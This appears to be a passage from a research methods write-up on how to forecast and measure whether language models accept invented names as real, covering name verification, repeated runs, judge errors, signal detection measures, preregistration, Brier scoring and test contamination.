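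Where matching is impossible, statistical controls can help. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, the correlation between relational linearity and hallucination stayed at 0.67 to 0.70 after separate adjustments for length and for five ratings of how closely the names resembled those of real things.

Some ways of choosing items that make sense in other research would spoil this test. *MemoReason* (2026), which examines how a model's memory affects its reasoning about a text, has rules for inventing names that forbid slight edits of famous names and ordinary surnames. Those rules help keep a model's knowledge from interfering, but here they would exclude the invented names that most resemble real ones. Nutter and colleagues needed items that a model could classify correctly at the start, so they dropped five of 156 candidates because the model misjudged whether they were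 real. Four of the five were made up. A forecaster who did the same would delete the errors the forecast is supposed to predict.

### Checking that the names are not real

An exact search of a large text collection, like Jung and Gonen's search of Dolma, is the usual first check that a name is invented, but it misses anything the collection leaves out. Dolma stops in 2023, so a product named in 2025 would be mistaken for an invented one.

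A test should also check whether each name appeared in the model's training data, which is a separate question from whether the thing exists. Researchers can do this only for models with public training data, so Jung and Gonen included OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma. Srinivas and colleagues had too many synthetic names to look up one by one, so they searched the Pile for only a sample, but a forecast about individual names requires a search for every one.

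Exact searches miss small differences in spelling. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* audited its questions by looking up each name in Wikipedia and Wikidata and also flagging near matches. The audit passed 2,995 of 3,000 questions and caught cases such as "Captain Kasi", which resembles "Captain Käsig". But it also passed questions about an invented person called "Emily Brown", a name many real people share. Searching an encyclopedia can show at most that nobody well known has a name, so this test works poorly for ordinary personal names.

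Software packages suit this kind of test much better, because anyone can look them up in an official registry. Churilov checked 2,464 candidate names in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as absent only if all four checks agreed, and classed names with conflicting results as "unknown". He then compared the date of each existing package with the time a model wrote its name. Of these names, 161 had belonged to real packages all along, and another 25 became real packages afterwards. Churilov still counts those 25 as fabrications because no package had the name when the model wrote it.

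A test of acceptance can follow the same rule. The researchers would check every name just before and just after they question the model and store the dates with the results.

### Recording what the model does

The result for each name should be the share of runs in which the model accepts it, rather than a single yes or no. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) uses a similar target for wrong answers in general. If a model accepts a name half the time, the share measured over 20 runs will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

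Testing with a single run is riskier for forecasts about particular names than for forecasts about overall rates. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks to carry out with software tools, where the model should complete one task in each pair and decline the other. Kimi K2.5 did the full set three times at temperature 0. Its results varied between runs on 37.3% of the tasks it should have declined, although the share of pairs it got fully right stayed between 33.5% and 36.8%. A single run would therefore give a good estimate of the model's average but would not reliably show which tasks it fails.

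Each name also needs to be tested with several phrasings, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes errors that disappear when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Nutter and colleagues address this by averaging each item's score over several framings. This works for questions of the same kind, but questions that ask whether something exists need a separate average from questions that presuppose that it does, since acceptance can differ so much between them.

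The test should include real names to control for general caution, but famous names are too easy. Galeone and colleagues included obscure questions, such as the capital of Nauru, and real names that might sound invented, such as Vanuatu.

Another model will probably have to judge the replies, and its mistakes can look like fabrications. Srinivas and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 90.8% of labels. Suppose a judge with a similar error rate, 9%, reads replies about 1,000 invented names, of which the tested model accepted 20. The judge will mark about 88 of the 980 rejections as acceptances, far more than the 20 real ones. A judge that errs more often on close names could also create a false trend, so people should check a sample from every band.

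Automatic scoring without a judge also makes errors. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, scored models' answers by matching them against lists of accepted answers. A human check showed that this method missed 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because the lists were incomplete or the replies were wordy.

The judge should also record hedged replies separately, because the test concerns confident assertions. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, the judge matched human labels on all 200 replies that people checked, but under its instructions, "I am not sure, but his name might be John" counted as a hallucination.

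### Telling discrimination from caution

Suppose one model accepts 90% of real names and 40% of invented ones, while another accepts 50% and 10%. The second fabricates much less, but it also rejects half of the real names. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the willingness to say yes. The measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

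d′ = z(share of real names accepted) − z(share of invented names accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%, −0.25 for 40% and −1.28 for 10%. In this illustration, the first model scores 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and the second scores 0 + 1.28 = 1.28, so the first is better at telling real names from invented ones, even though it fabricates four times as often.

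The willingness to say yes is the *criterion*:

c = −½ × [z(share of real names accepted) + z(share of invented names accepted)]

The response criterion is −0.51 for the first model and 0.64 for the second, and a lower value means that the model accepts names more readily. Real models differ in both d′ and the criterion. In *AgentAbstain*, d′ for telling the two kinds of task apart ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar d′ values (1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 acted much more readily.

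The distinction between the criterion and d′ matters to a forecaster because the criterion changes easily. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift models' bias towards one answer. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons and d′ in only three, so the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. A new system prompt may therefore make a model more or less likely to accept every name while leaving the names' ranking much the same. In that case, the forecaster would need to adjust the probabilities but could keep the ranking. The study did not test invented names, so this remains a prediction.

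Across 168,000 trials, temperature changed discrimination as well as the criterion, although Cacioli had expected it to change only the criterion. A forecast should therefore fix the temperature too.

A single value of d′ can mislead. If a model accepts every real name, z has no finite value, so researchers substitute a share slightly below 100%. Ranjan and colleagues found that their models recognised all of their own words, and warn that d′ could then no longer separate ability from bias. Including obscure real names in the test helps, because models seldom accept all of them.

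The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally for real and invented names. Cacioli compared correct and incorrect answers and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. Suppose the first model above became more cautious, and its z fell by only 0.6 for real names for every 1 it fell for invented ones. When it accepted 10% of invented names, it would still accept about 75% of real ones. Its d′ would have risen from 1.53 to 1.95, although its underlying ability had not improved. It is safer to vary the threshold for acceptance and compare the whole curve of results.

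### Fixing the forecast in advance

The forecaster should write down a probability for every test name before anyone asks the model about them. A written plan should also fix the measure of closeness, the scoring and the size of improvement that would count as success. Churilov committed to a plan of this kind before checking the registries and logged 20 later decisions with dates and reasons. Thirteen came before the first check, six after it but before any group results, and one after the analysis. However, the plan sat on a private computer, so readers have to trust its dates. Cacioli avoided this problem by registering a plan with an outside service.

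A forecaster needs results from names outside the test set to fit the forecast. The claims they can make depend on how much the test names differ from the names used for fitting.

| New to the forecaster | What a good forecast would show |
|---|---|
| The names only | Closeness predicts errors within familiar fields |
| A whole field, such as law | The same pattern holds across fields |
| The model | The pattern does not depend on one model's habits |

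Even the first row needs care when researchers build names from shared parts. If "Battle for Wagner" is among the known results and the test includes other names that begin "Battle for", a forecaster may have learned only how the model treats that phrase. Names that share a part should go into the same group.

A forecast based on closeness then has to beat simpler forecasts. One uses the model's average acceptance rate for that form of question. Another uses name frequency, which for an invented name has to mean the frequency of its parts. When the model is new, the forecaster should also compare the forecast with the rate at which older models accept the same names.

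These comparisons keep the test from crediting closeness with what clues in the question contribute. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) examines how much predictors of hallucination rely on such clues instead of the model's knowledge. On one set of questions, a probe's ranking score fell from 0.89 to 0.70 when the test took the subject domain into account. A forecaster may still use these clues, as long as the test accounts for them separately.

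### Scoring the forecast

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast f and the result o, which is 1 if the model accepts the name and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. The table is an illustration with made-up forecasts and results for four of Jung and Gonen's invented names.

| Name | Forecast | Accepted? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
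| levamisole dermatitis | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| hemophilia lymphoma | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| pericline circuit | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Hama Battle of Fort | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The detailed forecast's average score is 0.225, where lower is better. If the model had accepted half of the earlier names, a forecaster who knew only that would give every name a probability of 0.5 and score 0.25. The detailed forecast is therefore 10% better.

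A ranking measure is the share of pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected name, in which the accepted name had the higher forecast. The forecast orders three of the four pairs here correctly, for a score of 0.75. Halving every probability would leave this score unchanged but worsen the Brier score to 0.28, which is worse than that of the simple average. A registry that can reserve only 100 package names needs a good ranking, while accurate probabilities matter more to a hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect.

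No forecast can reach a Brier score of zero if the model's answers vary. For a name that the model accepts on 70% of runs, even a perfect forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21. Researchers can estimate this limit from repeated runs, as the memory researchers did by splitting their data in half.

### How quickly would a forecast go out of date?

Once researchers publish their invented names, later models may train on them. A model might then reject "levamisole dermatitis" because its training data labeled the term as fake, and the forecast would look wrong for a reason unrelated to closeness. Jung and Gonen plan to release their method as well as their list, so others can create new names.

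Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. Churilov reused coding prompts that had been public since January 2025 and notes that the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their error rates look too low. The study had no new prompts for comparison. A later test could mix published and new fabricated names that are equally close to real ones. If a model rejected the published names more often, that would suggest it had learned from them.

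Researchers can also keep some names private and publish only a *hash*, a short code computed from the file that lists them. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code to confirm that the list hasn't changed. Testing a commercial model on the names still reveals them to its developer, so running open models on the researchers' own computers keeps the names more private.

Invented names can also become real. About 1% of the false package names in Churilov's study were registered as real packages within about six months. Part of the list accidentally became public during that time, with no visible effect on registrations. One of the 104 exposed names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others. With numbers this small, the study could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

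Changes to the model are harder to see from outside. Churilov tested DeepSeek V3.2 through an address that always points to the developer's current model, and some replies from that period were labeled as coming from a newer version. The surrounding software can matter as much. In *AgentAbstain*, Kimi K2.5 completed 64% of the legitimate tasks with one set of tool-running software and 81% with another. A forecast should therefore name the exact model version, the prompt, the tools and the date.

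Updates may not remove a model's old errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorise false claims that they themselves produce during training, so an update might make a false name more likely. Researchers could see when the forecast needs new data by testing the model on the same small set of private names after each update.
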